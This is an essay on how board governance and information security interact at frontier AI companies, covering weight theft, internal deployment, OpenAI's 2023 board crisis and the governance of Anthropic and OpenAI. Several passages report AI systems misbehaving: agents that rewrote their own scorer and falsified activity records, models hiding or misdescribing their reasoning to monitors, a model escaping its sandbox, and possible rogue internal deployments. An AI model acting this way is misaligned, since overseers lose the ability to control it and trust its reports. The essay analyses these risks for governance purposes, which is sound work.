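# Board governance and security in frontier AI companies: how each depends on the other

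## What frontier AI companies protect, and who runs them

A frontier AI company builds artificial intelligence models at or near the most capable in existence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the best known. Like other large companies, each has a board of directors to supervise its managers and a security staff to keep intruders away from what it owns. Their product sets them apart, because some of their models can find unknown flaws in the software that banks and hospitals run on. A small number of executives and directors, whom the public did not choose, decide what happens to those models.

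### Models, weights and algorithmic insights

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, compare its output with the output the trainers wanted, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this process for weeks or months. To run the finished model, a computer loads the weights, converts the user's request into numbers, and calculates an answer a fragment of a word at a time.

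Most frontier companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them intervene at several points. Filters can block a request for help with a biological weapon before it reaches the model, and other software checks the answers. Staff can use logs to spot a customer who is using the model for hacking, then close the account. Companies also train the model to refuse some requests.

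Anyone who copies the weights leaves nearly all of this behind, because the filters, logs and accounts sit on the company's servers and not in the file. The refusals do travel with the file, but its new owner can train the model further and wear them away. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, pointed out that a thief needs only two other things to run a model with no restrictions or monitoring. One is computing power, and running a model takes far less of it than training one. The other is the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation into which the weights fit, and a thief might be able to work that out from the weights themselves. Nor can the company call a copy back. RAND knew of one clear instance, and possibly a second, of a leading model leaking for good, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company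 Mistral in early 2024. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Once they have, guarding any particular copy is pointless.)

Know-how is the other thing worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems materially better, more efficient or easier to deploy. Some concern training, such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models. Others improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Others make a finished model cheaper to run, as when engineers store its weights at lower precision to save memory. The definition excludes raw data, model weights and anything already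 covered in textbooks.

These insights are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress multiplies what a given set of chips can do by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. By this estimate, a rival who acquired a year's worth of insights could match the original developer with slightly more than a third of the hardware.

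Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a working model that day, while stealing the insights behind it gives the thief no model but some of the capacity to build that one and its successors. Someone who obtained the human-feedback technique before its publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on. A thief without chips, data and engineers could make little use of the insights, but could sell them to someone who has those resources. Insights can also be much smaller than weights. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, while some of the most valuable insights fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's could leak through an overheard phone call.

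### Internal deployment and danger before release

Companies use their models internally long before they sell them. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. Some writers apply the term only to models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also include publicly sold models because these may be doing sensitive work inside the company. Existing laws may already cover some internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release.

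The sensitive work includes writing code for the next model, generating its training data, testing it, helping with safety research and maintaining the computers this work depends on. Charnock and colleagues note that a faulty or compromised model doing this work could skew the safety research, insert weaknesses into the code or poison the next model's training data.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that, unlike most products, AI models can be dangerous before they are released. Somebody may steal an unreleased model, an employee may misuse it, or an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) may pursue a goal that nobody intended, possibly during training. A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping its staff from using a model, but the risk of theft lasts as long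 as the weights exist. METR still wanted companies to test models before release, but argued that testing at that point comes too late for these dangers. It conceded that keeping quiet about a model gives some protection.

In early 2025 much of this was a warning about the future, but it no longer is. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies judged that the public faced no immediate threat. They informed the US government, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. One reason they gave for running such tests is that early discovery gives defenders time to act, so internal use of unreleased models can reduce danger as well as create it.

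Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hold models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Axios (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

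### Shareholders, directors and managers

Most frontier AI companies have the same basic structure as other corporations. Shareholders own the company and elect its directors, who form the board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees risk. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other senior executives, runs the business from day to day.

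Real companies depart from this pattern, usually by giving some shares more votes than others or by giving an outside body a say in who joins the board. At Anthropic that body is a trust, and at OpenAI it is a foundation. Anthropic's founders also hold a special share. On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, this share means they will largely run the company indefinitely.

Most directors work part-time, many sit on several boards, and they know the company mainly through what management shows them. Boards therefore delegate detailed oversight to committees, which are small groups of directors with a defined subject. A committee can spend a day on a matter that gets twenty minutes at a full board meeting. An audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditors, a compensation committee sets executives' pay, and a risk committee, where a company has one, monitors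 the risks the business faces or creates. Companies also use "committee" or "council" for groups of employees who review new models. Management decides how much power these groups have, whereas a board committee gets its power from the board and can question management on the board's behalf.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their interests rather than the directors' own. In Delaware, the US state whose law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, this duty has two main parts. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and keep their private interests out of the decision. Courts seldom second-guess directors who have done both, even when the decision loses money. But directors of an ordinary company who shelved a profitable product purely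 for the public good would need to explain how shareholders gained from it in the long run.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) eases that difficulty. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. OpenAI's operating company is a PBC, as is Anthropic, which describes its mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October application to sell shares to the public, gives the company's legal name as Anthropic, PBC. By its stock market debut in November, it was on course to become the most valuable PBC, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

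Delaware law requires directors to balance the three interests but does not rank them. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Employees, customers and the general public cannot sue. Directors are therefore well protected legally if they want to put safety ahead of revenue, but they will rarely face a legal challenge if they don't.

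### Four sources of danger

Outside attackers are the obvious threat, ranging from lone amateurs and criminal gangs to the intelligence services of powerful states. RAND's five security levels grade a company's protection by which of these attackers it could stop. A foreign intelligence service that broke into Anthropic or OpenAI to copy the models behind the cryptography findings would be such an attacker. Anthropic says both companies have tightened security around their most capable models.

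Employees and contractors can do harm without breaking in. A few may sell secrets or give in to blackmail, but much of the harm involves no malice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that researchers letting something slip in casual conversation or a conference talk is a major risk, and that technical controls alone cannot deal with it. Security specialists use the term insider threat for harm by anyone with legitimate access. This includes executives, who also pose a separate problem.

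A company's leaders can do damage without stealing anything or breaking internal rules, since they write the rules. They might release a model against the advice of their own safety staff, or secretly use a powerful one for private ends. Some of the employees who spoke anonymously to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but their fears are not evidence that any executive has done so. In response, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even when doing so is costly.

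The last source is the AI system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-release models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with the developers' intentions, and the coverage of safeguards in its internal tests.

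METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the best outside estimate of how far a model could go without anyone noticing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the study. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. These findings applied to early spring, and METR expected its conclusion about shutdown to weaken within months. The companies could also withdraw silently or redact what they had shared, although METR reported that no redaction mattered to its conclusions except where it said so.

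The sources can combine. An intelligence service may recruit an engineer instead of attacking the network, and an outsider may get in with an employee's stolen password.

### Security and governance

For a frontier AI company, security means confidentiality, integrity and control over use. Confidentiality fails when somebody copies the weights or learns an insight they should not have. Integrity fails when somebody secretly alters a model, for example by adding material to its training data that makes it favour one person's interests. Control over use fails when someone, or the model itself, uses the model for a purpose nobody authorised, which can happen even if nobody has stolen or altered it. Information security textbooks usually list availability as the third element, meaning that a system works when its users need it. Availability matters a good deal to customers but has less to do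 with catastrophe. RAND's 2024 study covered only the theft and copying of weights, not integrity or misuse, so a high rating on its scale is evidence about confidentiality and little else.

Governance is how a company allocates authority, information and accountability. Authority determines who may start a training run, approve a release or order a halt. Information covers who hears about a bad test result or a break-in, how soon, and from whom. Accountability means that someone must answer for a decision and can face consequences for it. Shareholders can vote out a director, a board can dismiss its chief executive, and a court can hold a director or chief executive liable. Company charters tend to be most explicit about authority, but a committee with a clear right to stop a release may not learn of a reason to stop it until a week after the model has gone on sale.

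## Why a decision to hold back a model depends on security

If the committee does hear in time and the board votes to keep the model off the market, the vote instructs the company's staff, but it does not stop a foreign intelligence service, an employee who plans to sell a copy, or an AI agent inside the company's network from copying the weights. The weights are still on the company's servers, and the harm the directors feared becomes possible as soon as somebody runs a copy elsewhere. The decision therefore works only if the company keeps control of every copy for as long as the model stays dangerous. A vote alone cannot ensure this, but directors can fund the necessary security and check that it is in place.

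Security depends just as much on good decisions, because security staff enforce the rules that the company's leaders set. They may be able to stop an outsider from stealing the weights, but they have no grounds to block a release that the chief executive approves, and guarding the servers well does not prevent customers from buying access once the model is released.

### Technical and institutional control

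*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done. Institutional control depends on technical control, because an order to stop a system is useless if nobody can carry it out. But the ability to stop a system gives little protection if nobody is in a position to order its use.

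For a board, institutional control has four conditions. Directors must see the worrying test results, have the right to halt the release, hold pay and positions that do not depend on it, and receive the results in time to halt it. Even then, they may hesitate to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

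Rosenbacke and colleagues are mostly concerned with misbehaving AI systems, but their definition of technical control also applies to theft, since a company cannot shut down a stolen copy. They also point out that an irreversible step can be controlled only before it happens. The theft of a model's weights is irreversible, so the directors lose their authority over the model as soon as the weights are stolen.

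Holden Karnofsky's (2023) *What AI companies can do today to help*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, advised AI companies to work on both governance and security. It urged them to go beyond the security that normal commercial incentives would call for. (A company has reason to spend up to what a theft would cost it, but most of the harm from a stolen dangerous model would fall on other people.) Good enough security could take years to build, so Karnofsky suggested hiring people to experiment with exotic arrangements before anyone needed them. Karnofsky worried that cautious developers would gain a lead and use it to make their systems safer, until an incautious developer stole the model and rushed ahead with it.

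On governance, the essay recommended legal forms such as the public benefit corporation, and executives and directors "capable of making the hard calls well". Karnofsky wanted companies to work out in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, and when extremely expensive security would be worth the money. Only the people in charge can answer the second question. Karnofsky also thought that a company's promises about such moments should generally be non-binding, because the future is too hard to predict. That is reasonable, but it means that much depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time.

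Karnofsky had a personal stake in his advice. He disclosed on his blog, Cold Takes, that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI and held equity in both. He has since joined Anthropic, and discussed the job in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how the two kinds of control combine. Its figures are purely illustrative and describe no real company.

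Let D be the probability that the board withholds a model that really is too dangerous to release. Let r be the monthly rate of compromise, meaning theft of the weights or any other loss of control over them. In a very short stretch of time dt, the chance of compromise is r × dt. If r stays constant, the probability that the model is still secure shrinks by that proportion again and again, and after T months it stands at exp(−rT). The decision to withhold succeeds only if the board makes it and the model then stays secure:

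P = D × exp(−rT)

Suppose a company has a good board (D = 0.9), poor security (r = 5 per cent a month) and a model that will stay dangerous for a year (T = 12). The chance that the model stays secure is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55, so P is about 0.49. A board that never released a dangerous model would raise P only to 0.55. Keeping the original board and cutting r to 1 per cent a month would raise P to 0.80.

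With a weak board (D = 0.4) and the better security, P is about 0.35. Perfect security would raise it only to 0.40, whereas replacing the weak board with the good one would raise it to 0.80. The product of two probabilities can never exceed the smaller one, so a company should first improve whichever is weaker, its board or its security.

A board also needs much better security to hold a model back for years than for six weeks. A theft becomes more likely than not after about 14 months if r is 5 per cent a month, and after nearly six years if r is 1 per cent. For the good board with poor security, perfecting the board helps more than cutting r to 1 per cent if the model has to stay secure for less than about 2.6 months. Over longer periods, cutting r helps more.

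### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats D and r as separate, but the same people influence both. Directors approve the security budget, and executives decide who works on what. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If a change of leadership raised D from 0.4 to 0.9 and also lowered r from 5 to 1 per cent, P would rise from 0.22 to 0.80. Treating a perfect board and better security as alternatives therefore understates the value of a good board.

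Security also affects the board's decision itself, because directors rely on test results and logs that somebody may have altered. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 changed the program that scored them and falsified records of their own activity. Engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. In the weeks between, even a conscientious director would have been relying on wrong information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against judging a company by one component alone, because risk arises from how its digital systems, hardware and governance interact. They therefore want auditors to examine information security and safety decisions together.

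Rivals are a harder problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model four months into the year, guarding the first one for the other eight achieves much less. The effective T is then four months, which raises P to about 0.74 in the original example, but success is worth less because the world has gained only four months.

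Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow only its own work, so no board can fix this alone. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), doubts that limits within the United States would be enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so international coordination is likely to be necessary.

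Security matters even when rivals are close behind, because theft is one way they catch up. Poor security may also let the model reach someone who could never have built it and who has less reason than a commercial competitor to add safeguards.

Neither D nor r covers misuse by the company's own leaders. If the board withholds a model and the security team prevents its theft, the outcome is a complete success under the formula, even if the chief executive secretly uses the model for private purposes.

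Finally, the formula does not count time gained. If a thief takes the model in the eleventh month, the outcome is a failure under P, even though defenders have had ten months to repair the software the model could attack. Another measure is the average number of months, out of twelve, during which the company both withholds the model and keeps it secure. This is D × (1 − exp(−rT)) / r. With the good board, it is 8.1 months under poor security and 10.2 under better security. Poor security looks much less harmful on this measure than on P. The average suits dangers that shrink as defenders prepare, while P suits those that preparation does little to reduce.

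### Four combinations of governance and security

With D at 0.9 or 0.4 and r at 1 or 5 per cent, the formula gives four cases over twelve months.

| Governance | Security | Chance of success (P) | Average months withheld and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.80 | 10.2 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.49 | 8.1 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.35 | 4.5 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.22 | 3.6 |

A company with strong governance and strong security can use the time it gains by holding back a model to improve the model's safeguards or to warn the people whose systems it could attack. Anthropic and OpenAI gave such a warning when they told the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography. The company is still exposed to rivals and to thieves skilled enough to get past its security.

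If a company has strong governance but weak security, its directors can rightly decide to hold back a model and still have it stolen. They may not find out, because a thief who copies the model's files leaves the originals in place. The board could then believe for months that it has contained the danger, and may put off warning anyone.

The company with weak governance and strong security ranks lower in the table, but that ranking depends on the invented figures. If its board had a D of 0.7, P would be 0.62 and the company would rank above the one with a good board and poor security. The table also makes this company look better than it is, because the formula leaves out misuse by leaders. Leaders who want to misuse a model face the least resistance at this company, where strong security keeps the model under the control of people nobody can overrule.

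When board governance and security are both weak, the company will probably release the model before anyone steals it. Security would still be worth having. The formula treats release and theft as equally bad, but for most models theft is worse, because a thief can use the model without the company's filters and monitoring.

A real company can fit more than one row. It may have an excellent procedure for public releases and hardly any for internal deployment, or servers that are secure against a criminal gang but not against one of its own engineers.

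### Models held back in November 2026

Mills's report of 24 November 2026 on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI concerns decisions to hold back a model. Such models are publicly known to exist. As Mills notes, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Her anonymous sources said that the most advanced models were "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. The number of sources makes invention unlikely, but readers cannot tell how many had seen the tests themselves.

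Under the internal-only policy that staff were debating, the companies could still offer products built on the models to the public. Such a policy raises D in the formula but leaves r unchanged, and it removes the end date. For any constant r above zero, exp(−rT) falls towards zero as T grows, so a company that intends to withhold a model indefinitely has to keep improving its security, delete the weights, or hope that the danger passes.

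Using a model internally also makes compromise more likely than storing it would. A company could keep stored weights encrypted on a disconnected machine, but a model that hundreds of researchers and their AI agents use every day has to run on connected machines, and each account with access adds to the risk because somebody could steal or abuse it. If the model is hard to control, it may also cause harm from inside the company without any theft. Anthropic's spokesperson was therefore right that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training, and said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, to allow for more security.

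Six days later, Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect its weights and improve its alignment. Johnson (2026) quoted two other decisions by the company in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and it limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

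These three measures depend on security to different degrees. A company that pauses a release already has the weights, and the pause protects nobody if someone steals them. Limiting internal use helps somewhat because fewer people and agents can reach the model, but the weights can still be stolen. Postponing training is the safest of the three because there are no weights to steal yet. The delay helps only if the company uses it to reduce r before training begins.

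OpenAI had made a comparable decision in August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A failure of technical control prompted that decision, whereas Amodei wrote that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

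Karnofsky had worried in 2023 about running a company through such a moment while angry investors asked about the value of their shares. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, according to Nolan. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react in other cases, and six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently shelving a finished product.

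Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The episode also shows little about the board's power, because the chief executive was willing to stop. The harder case is a board that wants to stop when the chief executive does not. Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress by January was not satisfactory, and the company itself will judge that progress.

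## Who can overrule management

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, against his wishes. Four days later it agreed to take him back. The episode remains the most severe public test of a board at a frontier AI company, and both people who want stronger boards and people who distrust boards cite it as evidence.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

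In 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors, the largest being Microsoft, held stakes in the subsidiary but had no vote over the non-profit's board, which chose its own members. The board's six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

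Sutskever and the three outsiders voted Altman out and removed Brockman as chairman. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. The directors made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had learned of the dismissal only moments before the public, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them.

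About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter. On 21 November the directors gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

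The staff had several reasons to side with Altman. Many were loyal to him, and the board had not told them what he had done wrong. Many also owned equity, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. A 2025 Harvard Law Review note, which Fried and Reiter cite, calls such employees "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the social mission.

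Although the model weights were on servers, much of OpenAI's algorithmic insight was in the heads of the employees who threatened to leave, and Microsoft already had a licence to use much of the company's technology. The threat worked because the directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the means of building the next model inside a company they controlled.

### Why the directors acted

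The reasons for the dismissal remain in dispute. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it was caused by a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

Toner gave a different emphasis in a podcast interview two months later, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that he had given them inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. In 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Fried and Reiter write that the board acted "apparently at least in part" because it thought the safety mission required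 it.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about it, even when no particular product alarms them. But none of the accounts shows that the directors were trying to stop a specific dangerous model. The events of November 2023 are therefore good evidence about whether a board can dismiss a popular chief executive, but much weaker evidence about whether it could make him hold back a release.

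### OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26 per cent of the equity, but its control comes from its authority to appoint and remove every director of the company, which it keeps under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, according to Stokel-Walker. Investors therefore cannot vote out the company's directors or those of the foundation, who choose their own successors. The main outside constraint on the foundation is supervision by the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

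A decision to release a model starts below the board. Under OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then intervene. The memorandum explicitly authorizes it to require changes to safety procedures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This authority matters because management writes those thresholds, and a committee that could only check compliance could not intervene if management set one too high.

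The company's directors also have more legal protection than those of an ordinary public benefit corporation. On safety and security matters, they must ignore investors entirely rather than weigh safety against shareholders' returns, Fried and Reiter write in their summary of the paper. The foundation can also veto major transactions.

OpenAI's foundation has the authority to overrule management, which many companies lack, but its independence is in doubt. When Fried and Reiter wrote, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people meant to restrain the company were also directing it. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. But she says of directors who sit on both boards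 that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

OpenAI has taken some steps to separate safety oversight from responsibility for the company's commercial results. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. Having two such people helps, but the foundation's full board decides who serves on the committee.

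Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA makes a different criticism in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog. Goldblatt accepts that OpenAI's structure creates real friction, but argues that it "fires on the wrong triggers". A power to halt releases can be used only when there is a release to halt, and steady commercial pressure may never lead to that point if it works through smaller decisions, such as shortening a round of testing or moving a team. Goldblatt adds that Delaware law lets companies shield directors from paying damages for careless decisions, which are the decisions a mission-driven company most needs to police.

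### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic chose its arrangement deliberately, whereas OpenAI's grew out of its origins as a charity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the public benefit form permits directors to balance the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to anyone for doing so. Anthropic created the trust to supply that accountability. It is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must use their powers to further the company's stated purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Most trusts instead benefit particular people.

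The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic filed in October to sell shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of them has a financial interest in Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may matter in a dispute over test results, when the trustees would have to decide whose technical judgement to believe.

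The trustees' main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders who belong to Founder LLC control the other three seats through a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The share has no economic value, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no four agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days.

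Unlike the trustees, the founders have a great deal of money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, each holding would have been worth roughly $21 billion, including about $4 billion for the 20 per cent each founder plans to keep. The special share lets them continue to control votes after they have given most of their equity away.

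Anthropic's trust can elect four of the company's seven directors, but it has a majority only when all four seats are filled. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who held each seat in early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but had not replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. That left three directors on each side, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. The trust went without its majority for about five months, even though the trustees could have filled the seat and no founder or investor had blocked them.

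Even with a full board, the trustees have only indirect influence over any particular model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that the S-1 denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They do receive advance notice of certain major actions, and loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But if they objected to a release, they would have to persuade or replace their four directors, who would then have to outvote the others and instruct Amodei.

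A release may not have to reach the board at all. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" that it must. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy left release decisions to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the policy. In some cases they had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead, but they did not need the consent of either.

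The board has since added a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. But according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls most board seats, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) reads the filing as showing who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

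### How the trust could end

According to Fried and Reiter, a super-majority of Anthropic's stockholders can terminate its Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors the trust appointed. They call this power a "kill switch", while Anthropic calls it a failsafe. When they wrote in May 2026, the full terms were not public. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected to this secrecy and argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let stockholders override the trust without its consent, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

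The founders' new share may have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to do so. In that filing, Anthropic describes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, which carries votes only on limited matters. If the founders' 50.1 per cent also counts in a vote to end the trust, outside investors cannot reach a super-majority without them.

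The switch would then protect the founders from the trust more than it would protect investors. The founders would still need the employees' support, which is a real constraint, but Anthropic's employees might give it. Almost all of OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive when the board fired him.

When the founders' share lapses, the trust will have more influence over board elections than any other single party. Anthropic will also divide its directors into three groups serving staggered three-year terms at that point, so an outsider who gained control of the company's votes would need more than one annual election to take over the board.

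### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also restrain its managers by publishing a rule in advance. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was an early example. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes its central commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if their development gets ahead of the necessary safeguards. One long-standing critic says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens safely.

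In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes and the board approved them. The board had to consult the trust, but the trust had no veto. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the S-1, where Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but wants the rest of its programme for slowing the frontier to apply across the industry.

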